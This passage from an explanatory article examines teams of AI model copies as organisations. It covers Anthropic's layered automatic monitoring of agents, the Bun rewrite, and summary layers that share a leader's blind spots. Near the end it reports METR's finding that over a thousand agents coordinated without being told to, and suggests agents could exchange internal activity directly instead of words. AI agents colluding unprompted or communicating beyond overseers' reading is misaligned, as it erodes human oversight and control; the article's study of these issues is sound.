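The company already relies on machines to supervise its agents. According to Mint, an automatic monitor checks each action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked more than 20,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system looks for problems that develop slowly, including across several agents. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automatic review and passes about 50 of them to people.

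### The profile of a data centre

The measurements describe something closer to an organisation than to an enlarged brain.

| Component | What teams of copies have shown |
|---|---|
| Working memory | Each copy has its own limit, and the team shares only what its members write down |
| Breadth of knowledge | The same training for every copy, but many more sources read at once |
| Abstraction | No measured gain from adding copies |
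| Speed | Bun rewritten in 11 days instead of an estimated year, with 64 copies |
| Serial depth | No gain, and large losses when a team splits up a job that has to happen in order |
| Internal delay | Time spent reading messages and waiting for the slowest member |
| Lines of thought | 3 to 9 in experiments, 64 on Bun and 30,000 across a company |

Amodei's description of a country matches quite well how the copies are organised. He expected them to work separately or collaborate as people do, and like people they have trouble with vague instructions, duplicated effort and shared workspaces. The Bun port went about 33 times faster than Sumner's estimate for a human team. That is within Amodei's range of 10 to 100, but he was describing the speed of each copy, and much of Sumner's gain came from using many at once. None of the experiments tested whether millions of copies would achieve much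 more than thousands. On tasks that can't be divided, results got worse with the first few extra agents.

Patel's company is further from what exists. A central mind that read one 20-token line about each decision Anthropic's agents made in August would receive about 7,500 tokens every second, enough to fill a model that could hold a million tokens at once in a little over two minutes. It would need other copies to read the reports and pass on summaries, and each summary would leave something out. Anthropic's monitoring already works through layers of this kind. Patel's layers would have an advantage over human managers because they could all share the leader's judgement, but they would also share its blind spots.

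Copies with identical parameters don't necessarily have the same goals, either. The copies that wrote code for Bun tried to get it accepted, while the reviewers tried to find reasons to reject it, because Sumner had given them different jobs. Copies can also form a group that nobody planned. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that more than a thousand agents had coordinated without being told to.

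Faster links might change the profile. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents could eventually exchange their internal activity directly rather than through words. This should be much easier for copies of one model than for human brains, because the copies start with the same internal code and don't have to learn each other's. A copy that received another's half-finished thought would still have to fit it into its own working memory.
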